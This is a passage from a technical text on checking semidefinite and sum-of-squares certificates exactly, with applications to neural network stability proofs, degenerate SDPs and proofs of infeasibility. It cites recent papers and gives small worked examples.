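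**Leading minors** are the determinants of the upper left blocks, and they are also the pivots of fraction-free elimination, here 2, 6 and 13. If all are positive, the matrix is positive definite. Nonnegative leading minors do not prove that a matrix is positive semidefinite, since the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and −1 has leading minors 0 and 0. Proving semidefiniteness with minors requires checking every principal minor, including those that skip rows, and a matrix with N rows has 2ᴺ − 1 of them. Polak (2026), in *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube*, checked them all for four matrices with 10, 3, 2 and 13 rows, a total of 9,224 determinants. If those matrices are positive definite, 28 leading minors would have been enough. A single matrix with 100 rows has about 10³⁰ principal minors, too many to check.

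The characteristic polynomial of Q is t³ − 10t² + 26t − 13. Its signs alternate, so every term is negative when t is negative, and Q has no negative eigenvalues. The converse also holds, and zero eigenvalues need no special treatment. *Improving the lower bound on the Laughlin gap* (Gao, 2026) uses this test together with LDLᵀ elimination to check certificates that bound the energy gap of a model of electrons in a strong magnetic field. The matrices have up to 27 rows, and several have eigenvalues of exactly zero.

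| Test | Result for Q | Multiplications for N rows | If an eigenvalue is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDLᵀ elimination | 2, 3, 13/6 | about N³/6, on fractions | works with the rule for zero pivots |
| Fraction-free elimination | 2, 6, 13 | about N³/3, on whole numbers | works with the rule for zero pivots |
| Leading minors | 2, 6, 13 | the same, by fraction-free elimination | proves nothing |
| Characteristic polynomial | 10, 26, 13 | about N⁴ | works unchanged |

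When the elimination rejects a candidate, it also produces a point where the quadratic expression is negative. For b = 3/5, p = 1 and λ = 1/2, the pivots are 3/4 and −16/75, and working backwards from the negative pivot gives x = 16/15 and w = 1, where the expression equals −16/75. This rules out the candidate but doesn't show that the network is unstable, because the network never produces w = 1 from x = 16/15. It does produce w = 1 from x = 1, where the expression is −0.21.

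### How long the fractions get

Every number in fraction-free elimination is the determinant of some block of the original matrix. If the matrix is positive semidefinite and its diagonal entries have at most h binary digits, the determinant of a block with k rows has at most hk digits, so the numbers reach about hN digits by the end for an N × N matrix. LDLᵀ elimination needs numerators and denominators of similar length, but the program must cancel common factors after every operation to keep the lengths from multiplying at each step.

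In the 100 × 100 example, suppose the weights are in single precision and every nonzero weight has magnitude at least about 0.001. The weights are then multiples of 2⁻³³. If the entries of P are double-precision numbers of at least that magnitude, the entries of S are multiples of 2⁻¹²⁸. With diagonal entries up to a thousand, h is 138, and the last determinant can have more than 4,000 decimal digits.

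Rounding P and Λ to short fractions helps, and the margin determines how far one can round. Because S is linear in P and Λ, rounding them changes S by the stability matrix of the rounding errors. Suppose that neither C nor the combined matrix [A B] stretches any vector by more than a factor of 2. If E and F are the changes in P and Λ, the size of the change in S is at most

(1 + 2²) × size of E + (2 + 2) × size of F.

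Rounding to multiples of a unit q changes each entry by at most q/2. With 50 states, E has size at most 25q and F at most q/2, so S changes by at most 127q. If q is 2⁻¹⁸, which is between five and six decimal places, this change is less than half of a margin of 10⁻³. Larger weights require a smaller q for the same margin.

A common denominator for all entries is better than the simplest fraction for each, because adding fractions with different denominators makes the denominators multiply. These entries are short enough to print in full, so a reader can repeat the check without the original files.

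The weights limit the saving. Rounding them would change the network, so the entries of S are still multiples of 2⁻⁸⁴ and h is still 94. The program can instead compute S exactly and then round S itself. If it rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of 2⁻²⁰, no entry moves by more than 2⁻²¹, and subtracting 100 × 2⁻²¹ ≈ 0.00005 from each diagonal entry covers all the changes. This reduces h to 30 and the last determinant to about 900 digits. The proof is still exact, because the amount subtracted is a known fraction that bounds the effect of the rounding.

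In *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory*, Naceur, Wang and colleagues (2025) also round their solver's numbers before calculating exactly, to remove meaningless digits and avoid very long numerators and denominators.

### Rounding a factor

Nagerl and colleagues avoid the growth by doing the elimination in floating-point arithmetic. Their program computes the Cholesky factor R of S − tI, where t is about half the margin, and rounds R to short fractions. It then computes S − RᵀR exactly instead of bounding the error. If each diagonal entry of this difference is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, the difference is positive definite. S is then positive definite too, because it is the sum of the difference and RᵀR, which is positive semidefinite.

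For the one-state network with p = 1 and λ = 0.55, t = 0.045 and two decimals in R are enough:

```
R = | 0.84  −0.89 |        S − RᵀR = |  0.0444  −0.0024 |
    | 0      0.31 |                  | −0.0024   0.0518 |
```

The whole proof consists of multiplying one matrix by its transpose and then comparing row sums. In the 100 × 100 example, rounding R to multiples of 2⁻³² changes the row sums of RᵀR by less than 10⁻⁵. Apart from the exact entries of S, the numbers stay below about a hundred binary digits because no further multiplications follow.

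When the positive semidefinite matrix is itself an unknown, it can be written as RᵀR and the entries of R rounded instead. Rounding the matrix directly can give it a negative eigenvalue, but RᵀR stays positive semidefinite however R is rounded. The rounding error then affects other constraints in the problem, which may have enough slack to absorb it.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron*, did this with matrices of up to 1024 rows. They study how large a share of all triples of points one can choose without choosing all four triples of any four points. They prove that, as the number of points grows, the limit of this share is less than 0.557789. Their proof consists of positive semidefinite matrices that must satisfy about 1.3 million linear inequalities, all with the same upper bound B. Starting from the numerical matrices, they:

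- wrote each one as a sum of terms uuᵀ, dropping vectors u that were negligibly small;
- rounded the entries of each remaining u to multiples of 1/8,000,000;
- recomputed the left side of every inequality in whole numbers and took the largest result as the new B.

The conversion raised B by 8.7·10⁻⁸. Using multiples of 1/2,000,000 would have raised it by 5.7·10⁻⁷. The largest matrix, with 1024 rows, needed only 21 vectors.

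For a stability LMI, the same trick guarantees that P is positive semidefinite, which was already easy to check. S depends on P and Λ, so it still needs a separate test.

### Rounding and projecting

In equality form, rounding Q breaks the equations, so the program has to restore them. Peyrl and Parrilo's method rounds Q and then projects it, moving to the nearest matrix that satisfies the equations exactly. For sums of squares, the projection divides each coefficient's error equally among the entries of Q that contribute to it, as Naceur and colleagues describe. This is the same correction that Roux's rule bounds, but here the program computes it, using fractions.

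Take Roux's polynomial again, and suppose the solver returns q₁₂ = −1.9487 and q₃₃ = 2.8975, with the other entries correct to four decimals. The equation q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1 is off by 0.0001. Rounding to one decimal gives −1.9 and 2.9 and restores the other four entries exactly, but now q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ is −0.9. The projection subtracts a third of 0.1 from q₃₃ and from each copy of q₁₂:

q₁₂ = −19/10 − 1/30 = −29/15,  q₃₃ = 29/10 − 1/30 = 43/15.

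The equation now holds exactly, and the leading minors are 2, 1409/225 and 43712/3375. All are positive, so this Q proves that the polynomial is a sum of squares.

When does this work? Measure the distance between two matrices by the square root of the sum of the squared differences of their entries. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's Q, d its distance from the flat sheet of matrices that satisfy the equations, and e the distance that rounding moves it. The final matrix differs from Q in two ways. Projecting Q itself would move it by d, at right angles to the sheet. Rounding shifts the end point along the sheet by at most e. By Pythagoras, the total distance is at most √(d² + e²), and no eigenvalue can change by more than that. The projected matrix is therefore positive definite whenever

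d² + e² < μ².

Keeping more digits makes the rounding error e as small as necessary, so the method succeeds if the distance d from the solver's point to the sheet is less than the point's smallest eigenvalue μ. In the example, d is about 0.00006, e is 0.07 and μ is 0.67. If μ is smaller than d, more digits don't help, and the user needs more padding or a more accurate solver. This condition is only a forecast, and an exact test of the final matrix decides whether the method has succeeded. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) similarly requires the error to be small compared with the available margin.

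Polak wanted to find a constant C for which x₁x₂···x₈ + C has a certain sum-of-squares certificate on the cube where every variable lies between 0 and 1. De Klerk and Laurent had conjectured that the smallest such C is 1/80, or 0.0125. The solver's optimum was about 0.0107, so Polak fixed C at 0.011 and maximized the margin. Although C was nearly 3% above the optimum, the largest margin was only about 10⁻¹². A double-precision interior-point solver usually leaves errors in the equations larger than that, so Polak rounded a high-precision solution.

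The projection was also less simple than dividing errors equally, because Polak had used the symmetry of the problem to shrink the matrices, and each remaining unknown appeared in several equations. The general formula is

z = z₀ + Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹(c − Mz₀),

where z₀ lists the rounded unknowns and Mz = c are the equations. There were 155 unknowns and 67 equations. Exact elimination showed that no equation depended on the others, which guarantees that MMᵀ has an inverse. The result disproved the conjecture.

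One can also eliminate the equations before rounding, as in the matrix Q(t), and round only the free numbers. Rounding t = −1.9487 to −2 gives a valid Q directly. But the dependent entries then take all the error, which for q₃₃ is twice the error in t, whereas projection spreads it.

### Lifting

If the projected matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the certificate may still be worth saving. Naceur and colleagues look for upper bounds on quantities in quantum theory, such as how strongly two separated measuring devices can be correlated. The unknowns are operators, which behave like matrices of any size, and the bound ℓ on an expression f holds if ℓ − f = vᵀGv for some G ⪰ 0, where v lists products of the operators. (For operators, the transpose also reverses the order of products.)

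The smallest example has one operator X with X² = 1, f = X and v = (1, X). The eigenvalues of X can only be 1 and −1, so the right bound is 1. Suppose that, after rounding and projecting, the program has ℓ = 0.9999 and

```
G = |  0.49995  −0.5     |
    | −0.5       0.49995 |
```

The identity ℓ − X = vᵀGv holds exactly, but the smallest eigenvalue of G is −0.00005, and the bound ℓ is false. The lifting step adds 0.00005 to each diagonal entry of G, which makes G positive semidefinite and adds 0.00005(1 + X²) to the right side of the identity. Since X² = 1, this term equals 0.0001, so raising ℓ by the same amount restores the identity and gives a new bound of exactly 1.

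If v has s entries and the smallest eigenvalue of G is −h, this step raises the bound by sh. Naceur and colleagues obtain a rigorous h from ball arithmetic and prove that the step also works if the operators satisfy X² = X or lie in a box or ball. They found that s, which grows quickly with problem size, ends up dominating the loss. The step has the same effect as Jansson's correction of an objective value, but it produces an exact identity that others can check.

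A stability proof has no constant like ℓ to raise, because the decrease required of V goes to zero as the state approaches zero. If the repair leaves an error of c, so that V falls by at least ε‖x‖² − c at each step, the proof guarantees a decrease only while ‖x‖² is above c/ε. The state then reaches a small region around zero but need not converge to zero. The user therefore has to pad the Gram matrix beforehand to allow for the error.

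Henrion and colleagues extend lifting to problems where the unknowns are whole polynomials. They first convert each error into a constant, then absorb the constants by moving the unknown polynomial in a direction that the constraints allow. Their method depends on how the user describes the region. Describing the interval from −1 to 1 by 1 − x² ≥ 0 works, because

1 = ½(1 + x²) + ½(1 − x²),

and the first term has the positive definite Gram matrix ½I, which leaves room for small errors. Describing the same interval by 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0 fails at every degree, because products of these with sums of squares have odd degree and cannot cancel the highest even power. Adding the redundant inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 solves the problem.

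### Which neural certificates need this

Certificates with a quadratic V and a multiplier for each neuron are in inequality form, so they need neither projection nor lifting. The methods matter for sum-of-squares certificates, where V has degree four or more. ReLU fits this setting exactly, since w = max(0, v) holds precisely when

w ≥ 0,  w − v ≥ 0,  w(w − v) = 0.

All three conditions are polynomial, so the user must first replace tanh, which is not polynomial, with polynomial bounds and prove those bounds separately.

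The program can round the coefficients of V and the multipliers of the equations directly, because they can take any values. The multipliers of the inequalities must be sums of squares, so it rounds their factors instead. It then corrects all the errors by projecting the one remaining Gram matrix. Naceur and colleagues handle inequality constraints in this way. For a controller with 10 neurons and 4 states, a Gram matrix built on all monomials of degree one or two has 119 rows, which is small enough for exact elimination.

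### What exactness adds

For a candidate with a reasonable margin, exact arithmetic and Rump's test give the same result. The exact test requires less trust because it doesn't depend on the processor's rounding mode, the compiler's settings or a theorem about rounding. It can also settle cases where the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, which error-bounded arithmetic cannot.

Rump's test handles thousands of rows easily. Fraction-free elimination should take around a second on a matrix with 100 rows and 30-bit entries. With 1,000 rows, it needs a thousand times as many multiplications, on numbers ten times as long, so it probably takes hours. Rounding R scales much better because it replaces the elimination with a single matrix product of short numbers, and there is little reason to use anything else for a large matrix with a margin.

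Exactness also makes independent checks easy to write. At least two separately written programs verified each of Gao's certificates. To test that the check can fail, Gao changed all the whole numbers in a certificate by one part in a million or dropped one row, and the programs rejected it in either case. Such checks matter particularly here because the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the search and completed the proof under Gao's direction.

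### SMT solvers and proof assistants

An SMT solver, such as the Z3 that Roux tried on a control program, decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) uses Z3 for continuous-time systems. A first program proposes a candidate V, and Z3 looks for a state where V is not positive or where V increases. If Z3 finds one, the first program adds two linear inequalities, which require V to be positive and not increase at that state, and proposes a new V. If Z3 proves that no such state exists, V is a Lyapunov function. The first program may use floating-point numbers because the proof depends only on Z3. Z3 calculates exactly even with irrational roots, storing each as a polynomial and two fractions that enclose the root.

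Ahmed and colleagues report that the method handles systems with up to ten states in reasonable time. Roux's attempt ran for days on three states, so the time evidently depends on the formula as well as the number of states. For a quadratic V and a linear system, elimination does the same check with far less computation. But Z3 can handle nonlinear systems directly, without multipliers, and its counterexamples are states of the actual system.

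Proof assistants suit rational certificates well because checking such a certificate takes only whole-number arithmetic, whereas ValidSDP first needed a Coq proof of a theorem about floating-point rounding. Jeong and colleagues proved their bound in Lean 4, another proof assistant, including the argument that derives the bound from the matrices. For speed, Lean checked the 1.3 million inequalities with compiled code, so the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

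Checking a stability certificate in Lean would be a much smaller job. It would require the weights, P, Λ and R as fractions, the exact product RᵀR, and the comparison of row sums. If the formal statement were about the network x⁺ = Ax + Bφ(Cx) rather than about S, the proof would also fail when S was assembled with a wrong sign, an error that no test of S alone can detect.

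## When there is no margin or the solver reports infeasibility

A candidate can fail its check for four reasons: the padding was too small, the scaling was poor, the problem has solutions but no strictly feasible one, or no certificate exists. We can tell these apart by fixing ρ, keeping I ⪯ P ⪯ κI, and solving for the largest t with S(P, Λ) ⪰ tI, as in the second solve described earlier. For any P and Λ, this inequality holds strictly once t is negative enough, so the problem always has a strictly feasible point, and solvers can usually solve it even when they fail on the original problem. In the table, N is again the number of rows of S and r the largest error in an entry.

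| Largest t | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Well above Nr | Too little padding | Test the new P and Λ |
| Positive, but no larger than Nr | Poor scaling, or a mode that decays very slowly | Rescale, tighten the tolerance, solve again |
| Zero to within the solver's error, at every tolerance | Solutions exist, but none is strictly feasible | Remove the singular directions, or solve exactly |
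| Clearly negative | No certificate with this κ | Look for a proof that none exists |

For the one-state network with p = 1, the largest t is (1 − (0.5 + b)²)/2. That is 0.095 for b = 0.4, 0.0001 for b = 0.4999, zero for b = 0.5 and −0.105 for b = 0.6. A computed value near zero doesn't show whether a certificate exists, because a double-precision solver can hardly distinguish b = 0.5, which has a certificate with t = 0, from b = 0.5 + 10⁻¹², which has none.

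### A certificate with no margin

At b = 0.5 a positive state stays where it is, so no strict certificate can exist. With p = 1,

```
S = |  0.75        −0.25 − λ |        det S = −(λ − 0.5)²
    | −0.25 − λ     2λ − 0.25 |
```

The determinant is negative unless λ is exactly 0.5. At that value the entries of S are ±0.75, its eigenvalues are 0 and 1.5, and the quadratic expression is 0.75(x − w)². Exact elimination gives the pivots 3/4 and 0, which proves that S ⪰ 0, so V never increases. Rump's test can't prove this in any precision, because the amount it subtracts from the diagonal makes the smallest eigenvalue negative.

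The solver's tolerance also allows an unusually large error in λ here. If λ differs from 0.5 by h, the smallest eigenvalue of S is only about −h²/1.5. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can therefore accept any λ within about 0.0001 of 0.5, which is accurate to about four decimals instead of eight. Rounding the answer to three decimals happens to recover the exact solution.

Changing the weights usually destroys this kind of solution. For example, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 1, just as 0.5 and 0.5 do, but their stored double-precision values add up to about 1 + 3·10⁻¹⁷. The stored network therefore has no certificate, and exact arithmetic will show this. Trained weights almost never land exactly on the boundary by accident, so a missing margin usually comes from the structure of the problem.

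### Where missing margins come from

**Marginal modes.** The earlier limit on the margin, (ρ² − q²)κ, is zero when A or A + BC has an eigenvalue of size q = ρ. With ρ < 1, a slightly larger ρ usually solves the problem, but with ρ = 1 there is no room. Integrators are the common case. Take x⁺ = x − 0.5·tanh(x), where the state keeps its value unless the activation corrects it. Here A = 1, B = −0.5 and C = 1, so

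```
S = |  0           0.5p − λ   |
    |  0.5p − λ    2λ − 0.25p |
```

S has a zero in the corner, so no margin is possible, and S ⪰ 0 only if λ = 0.5p. With that λ, V falls by at least 0.75p·w² at each step, so the sum of all the w² is finite. This means w = tanh(x) tends to zero, and so does x. The singular certificate still proves convergence, but it needs this extra argument.

A sum-of-squares certificate can lack a margin because its equality constraints force the matrix Q to be singular. The decrease in V is zero at x = 0, so if the list of monomials z includes the constant 1, the diagonal entry of Q for that monomial must be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros along that whole row, so no admissible Q is positive definite. Deleting the constant from z removes the forced zero.

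The margin can be missing because of how the tool writes the problem. Some solvers accept only nonnegative variables, so the tool writes each free variable as the difference of two. Adding the same amount to both leaves their difference unchanged, and as a result the dual problem has no strictly feasible point. Jansson shows this on an antenna design problem with two free variables, where VSDP could not find a finite lower bound with the variables split, but its two bounds agreed to about eight digits without the split.

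A redundant neuron with zero input weights does not reduce the margin of a stability LMI, because its multiplier can grow until the neuron's diagonal entry is positive. It does cause problems in formulations whose unknowns are the products of activations.

### Removing the singular directions

Facial reduction replaces the problem with a smaller one that has a margin. This requires finding a nonzero matrix W ⪰ 0 such that ⟨W, S(P, Λ)⟩ = 0 for every P and Λ. W can be written as a sum of terms uuᵀ. If S ⪰ 0, the values uᵀSu are nonnegative and add up to zero, so each is zero, which implies Su = 0. Every solution therefore satisfies the linear equations SW = 0.

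At b = 0.5, the all-ones matrix works as W because the entries of S add up to p(1 − 1²) = 0. With e = (1, 1), Se = 0 gives λ = p/2, so S is 0.75p times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The only direction left is (1, −1), and the remaining inequality is 0.75p > 0, which has a margin that any test can confirm.

In general, the columns of a matrix U span the orthogonal complement of W's column space. The user imposes SW = 0 exactly, using fractions, and then tests UᵀSU ≻ 0 with any of the earlier methods. If the smaller problem still has no strictly feasible solution, the user repeats the step. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, describe the end point, where every solution has the form UZUᵀ and some solution has a positive definite Z.

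The search for W need not be rigorous. If SW = 0 holds exactly and UᵀSU is positive definite, then S is positive semidefinite no matter how W was found. A wrong guess makes the final test fail but can't produce a false proof.

### Deep networks lose their margin

The best evidence about missing margins in neural networks comes from a different kind of SDP. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies SDPs that check whether any small change to an image can change the label a classifier gives it. The method collects 1, the input and the outputs of all the layers in a vector v, and takes the matrix of all products vvᵀ as the unknown. This matrix must still be positive semidefinite, but it no longer has to have rank one.

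Here, unlike in a stability LMI, the network runs once, with no feedback loop, and the allowed inputs form a small box around one image. The problem is also in equality form, because the ReLU condition w(w − v) = 0 becomes an equation on the unknown matrix. In S, the condition appears only through the multipliers Λ.

Ueda and colleagues computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of an admissible matrix can be. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on the standard image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 50 test problems per dataset at each depth. The images had only 5 × 5 pixels so that the solver could work with 512-bit numbers.

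| Layers | Solved (MNIST) | Average margin (MNIST) | Solved (Fashion) | Average margin (Fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2·10⁻⁵ | 100% | 6·10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 2·10⁻⁶ | 100% | 5·10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8·10⁻⁸ | 98% | 2·10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 4·10⁻⁹ | 94% | 5·10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4·10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −3·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8·10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −7·10⁻¹⁰ |

At 16 layers the solver finished none of the problems. (The paper prints an average margin there as well, which is hard to square with that.)

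Ueda and colleagues conclude that strict feasibility is lost from about ten layers on, but the numbers are also consistent with a tiny positive margin. The true margin can't be negative, because running the network on any allowed input gives an admissible matrix, so the negative values are numerical error. Up to eight layers, the margin shrinks by a factor of 12 to 32 with every two layers added. Continuing that trend gives about 1.5·10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which is smaller than the error. A double-precision solver would fail whether the margin is zero or that small.

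The explanation is less certain than the measurement. If a neuron's upper bound in the problem is zero, its diagonal entry must be zero, so no admissible matrix is positive definite. But the experiments deleted every such neuron beforehand. Ueda and colleagues respond that quickly computed bounds miss some neurons that are always inactive. The problem still gives those neurons a positive bound, however, so the zero-diagonal argument doesn't apply to them. A second result shows that a neuron with very small weights limits the margin, but rescaling the weights to avoid this hardly helped.

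Removing or loosening constraints helped. On full-size images and with an ordinary double-precision solver, two existing methods solved 14% and 2% of the problems at ten layers and none at twelve. Dropping the upper and lower bounds on the hidden layers let the solver handle every problem up to twelve layers and 66% at sixteen, and barely weakened the certified bound. Allowing the ReLU equations an error of 0.01 let it solve 78% at twelve layers and 24% at sixteen, but weakened the certified bound noticeably. Both changes only enlarge the set of admissible matrices, so a bound that holds for the larger set also holds for the network.

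Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction and doubted that it would be practical. Each step requires solving another SDP, which may have numerical problems of its own.

Verification uses the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint, much as Λ does in S. A set of multipliers that passes an exact or error-bounded check gives a valid bound even if the original problem has no strictly feasible point. In that case, however, the best multipliers may not exist, and good ones may be very large and hard to find.

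### Monniaux's argument

Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, argues that missing margins are the normal case when SDPs serve to prove that a set of polynomial inequalities has no solution. Take y² ≥ 2 and y⁴ ≤ 1, which contradict each other. The proof is the identity

(2/3 + y²/3)(y² − 2) + (1/3)(1 − y⁴) = −1.

If both inequalities held, the left side would be nonnegative. The multipliers 2/3 + y²/3 and 1/3 are sums of squares, and an SDP solver can search for such multipliers.

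Monniaux then replaced y by 3a + b + 1. The contradiction is the same, but the SDP now has three free numbers α₁, α₂ and α₃, and every solution satisfies α₂ = 9α₁ − 10. The solvers SDPA and DSDP both stopped without finding a solution. An approximate answer is a true solution if it falls inside a small ball contained in the solution set. Here the solution set lies in a plane, so a floating-point answer practically always misses it, even with extra digits. One could first compute the plane's equation by algebra, but Monniaux points out that this is as hard in general as finding a solution by algebra, which would make the numerical solver unnecessary. He concludes that the approach is impractical.

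In Monniaux's own example, however, the plane is easy to find, and facial reduction can be done by inspection. The diagonal entry for the monomial ab is always zero, so the rest of its row must be zero too, and the only entry there that isn't already zero is 9α₁ − α₂ − 10. Deleting ab from the list of monomials therefore imposes the equation 9α₁ − α₂ = 10. After that, the row for a is always three times the row for b, because the polynomials depend only on 3a + b. Replacing a and b with 3a + b leaves blocks of two, one and two rows, all of which are positive definite at Monniaux's solution.

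His argument holds for problems with no visible structure. Of the 92 problems in SDPLIB, a standard test collection, Jansson counts 32 as ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make them infeasible. VSDP computed finite bounds for all 56 problems that were neither ill-posed nor infeasible. Stability problems should be ill-posed less often than those in SDPLIB, because a designer can usually accept a slightly slower decay rate in exchange for a margin.

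### Recovering a singular solution exactly

Sometimes the singular solution is the one needed, for example to prove that a bound is the best possible. Mathematicians who study spherical codes often face this. They ask how to place a given number of points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible, and an SDP bound proves an arrangement optimal only if the arrangement attains the bound exactly.

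Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, turn a high-precision numerical optimum into an exact one. They assume that both the problem and its dual are strictly feasible, and that some optimal pair of primal and dual matrices has ranks that add up to the number of rows. The result has the form TẐTᵀ, where T is an exact rectangular matrix and Ẑ is positive definite. The method again reduces the problem to a smaller block, but it takes the singular directions from the numerical optimum.

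The gain certificate for the one-state network shows the idea. Its matrix was

```
G(p, g) = |  0.19p − 1   −0.9p  |
          |  −0.9p        g − p |
```

and the smallest valid g was 100. Suppose the solver's G has an eigenvalue near zero, with an eigenvector close to (9.99998, 1). Round the eigenvector to (10, 1) and require that G times this vector be exactly zero. The first row gives p = 10 and the second gives g = 10p = 100. The trace of G is then 90.9 and its determinant is zero, so G ⪰ 0, and the bound of 100 is proved with nothing added. The vector (10, 1) also has a meaning. It is the worst case, a constant input that holds the state at ten times its size.

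Cohn and colleagues used the method to prove that a known arrangement of 1,050,624 points in 1,024 dimensions is optimal. They improved on the rounding procedure in *Exact semidefinite programming bounds for packing problems* (Dostert, de Laat and Moustrou, 2020), cutting the rounding time for that paper's largest problem from 8 hours to 30 seconds. A proof of this kind probably also exists for the 24 corners of a snub cube, but it needs more precision than the implementation could handle.

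The entries of the exact solution must also be fairly simple numbers. Klep, Leijenhorst and Magron (2026), in *Robust self-testing with CHSH mod 3*, state the condition as an exact optimum "over a number field of low algebraic degree", which means the entries are rational numbers or combinations of them with the roots of some low-degree polynomial. They used the method to find the exact winning probability, about 0.712, for a game in which two players share quantum particles. Much of what they wanted to prove followed from T alone, and T is usually far simpler than the full matrix.

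Kolmogorov and colleagues drop the requirement that the solution be simple. Their method starts from an approximate solution near one of the highest possible rank, and proceeds as follows:

1. Determine the rank numerically and choose that many independent columns.
2. Introduce unknowns Y for the vectors that the matrix sends to zero, and write this condition as polynomial equations alongside the original linear ones.
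3. Fix enough entries of the matrix at their approximate values that the solution nearby becomes isolated, meaning that no other solution lies arbitrarily close to it.
4. Solve the system exactly by computer algebra.

They prove that if the approximation is close enough, one isolated solution of this system is positive semidefinite. For the smallest λ in the one-state network with b = 0.4 and p = 1, the equations of step 2 are

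0.75y = 0.2 + λ,  (0.2 + λ)y = 2λ − 0.16.

Eliminating y leaves 50λ² − 55λ + 8 = 0, whose smaller root is the exact answer, (11 − √57)/20.

Kolmogorov and colleagues tested the method on degenerate problems from the literature and certified many on which an earlier, purely algebraic method had failed. Ordinary interior-point solvers assume the margin that these problems lack, so the team used a solver with facial reduction for the first step. The algebra in the last step also limits the size of problem the method can handle. A stability matrix with 100 rows has over a thousand unknowns, which is probably far too many.

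### Proving that no certificate exists

A solver that reports "infeasible" has found an approximate proof that the constraints contradict each other, and that proof needs checking as much as a candidate does. At b = 0.6, the all-ones matrix proves infeasibility. Its inner product with S is the sum of the entries of S, which the earlier formula gives as −0.21p, but the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix can't have a negative sum.

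In general the proof is a matrix W ⪰ 0 again. Write W as a sum of terms uuᵀ with u = (x, w), so that it amounts to a list of pairs (x, w). For each pair let x⁺ = Ax + Bw and v = Cx, and add up over the list:

```
M  = Σ (x⁺x⁺ᵀ − ρ²xxᵀ)
dᵢ = Σ (wᵢ² − wᵢvᵢ)        for each neuron i
```

Then ⟨W, S(P, Λ)⟩ = −⟨P, M⟩ + 2Σλᵢdᵢ. If M is nonzero and positive semidefinite and no dᵢ is positive, the right side is negative for every P ≻ 0 and Λ ⪰ 0, so no certificate exists. At b = 0.6 the list has the single pair (1, 1), with M = 0.21 and d = 0. At b = 0.5 the same pair gives M = 0, so W only identifies the singular direction.

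The solver returns a W along with the largest t, as the multiplier of the constraint S ⪰ tI. It usually makes each dᵢ only approximately zero. Multiplying every w in the list by 0.999 fixes this, because it reduces wᵢ² more than wᵢvᵢ. Rounding errors in M are harder to handle. If the network has some growing modes and some decaying ones, M normally has zero eigenvalues, which rounding can make negative. One can then prove a slightly weaker claim, that no certificate exists with I ⪯ P ⪯ κI for a chosen κ. For any such P, ⟨P, M⟩ is at least the sum of the positive eigenvalues of M minus κ times the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The claim holds if this bound is positive, which interval arithmetic is enough to prove.

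VSDP automates proofs of infeasibility for general SDPs, and Jansson gives one theorem for each form of the problem. In equality form, with ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ and X ⪰ 0, the proof is a list of numbers yᵢ with Σbᵢyᵢ > 0 and −ΣyᵢAᵢ ⪰ 0. In inequality form, which covers stability LMIs, C − ΣyᵢAᵢ must be positive semidefinite, and the proof is a matrix X ⪰ 0 with ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = 0 for every i and ⟨C, X⟩ < 0.

In Jansson's worked example, the problem is to find a 2 × 2 matrix X ⪰ 0 whose first diagonal entry is −0.01 and which satisfies 2x₁₂ + 0.1x₂₂ = 1. No such matrix exists, because a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative diagonal entry. The vector y = (−1, 0) proves infeasibility and can be checked by hand. SDPT3 returned about (−100.008, −0.00008). VSDP confirmed in interval arithmetic that this vector meets both conditions for a proof of infeasibility, so the small error in its second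 entry does not invalidate the proof. VSDP also found proofs for all four infeasible problems in SDPLIB.

### No certificate does not mean unstable

A proof of infeasibility concerns S, and S contains very little information about the activation. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x).

The two neurons cancel, and the state halves at every step. However, the LMI treats their outputs as separate variables, so it allows the pair x = 1, w = (1, 0). This pair gives x⁺ = 2.5, M = 5.25 and both dᵢ zero, which proves that no certificate exists even though the network is stable. If the two neurons are merged before solving, p = 1 works.

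The same thing happens less obviously in trained networks. A certificate has to prove that V decreases for every linear system x⁺ = (A + BDC)x, where D is any diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. A real network may never reach the combinations of slopes that make this impossible. It may also be stable without having any quadratic V that decreases at every step.

Even where the missing certificate reflects real behaviour, it is weak evidence of what that behaviour is. For example, S is the same for ReLU and tanh at b = 0.6, but a positive state grows without limit with ReLU, while a small positive state with tanh grows and then settles near 0.79.

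Proving instability requires an actual trajectory. The search can start from the states in W's list, because those are the states where V is hardest to decrease. For a ReLU network without biases, a single state can be enough, because scaling the state by a positive number scales the next state by the same number. If some nonzero x satisfies x⁺ = qx with q > 1, the trajectory starting at x grows without bound.

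## From the checked inequality to the network that runs

A proof that S is positive definite concerns only one matrix. To conclude that a network is stable on a device, an engineer also needs the weights the device stores, a bound on the rounding error at every step, and a correct theorem that links S to the network.

### A correct answer to a wrong inequality

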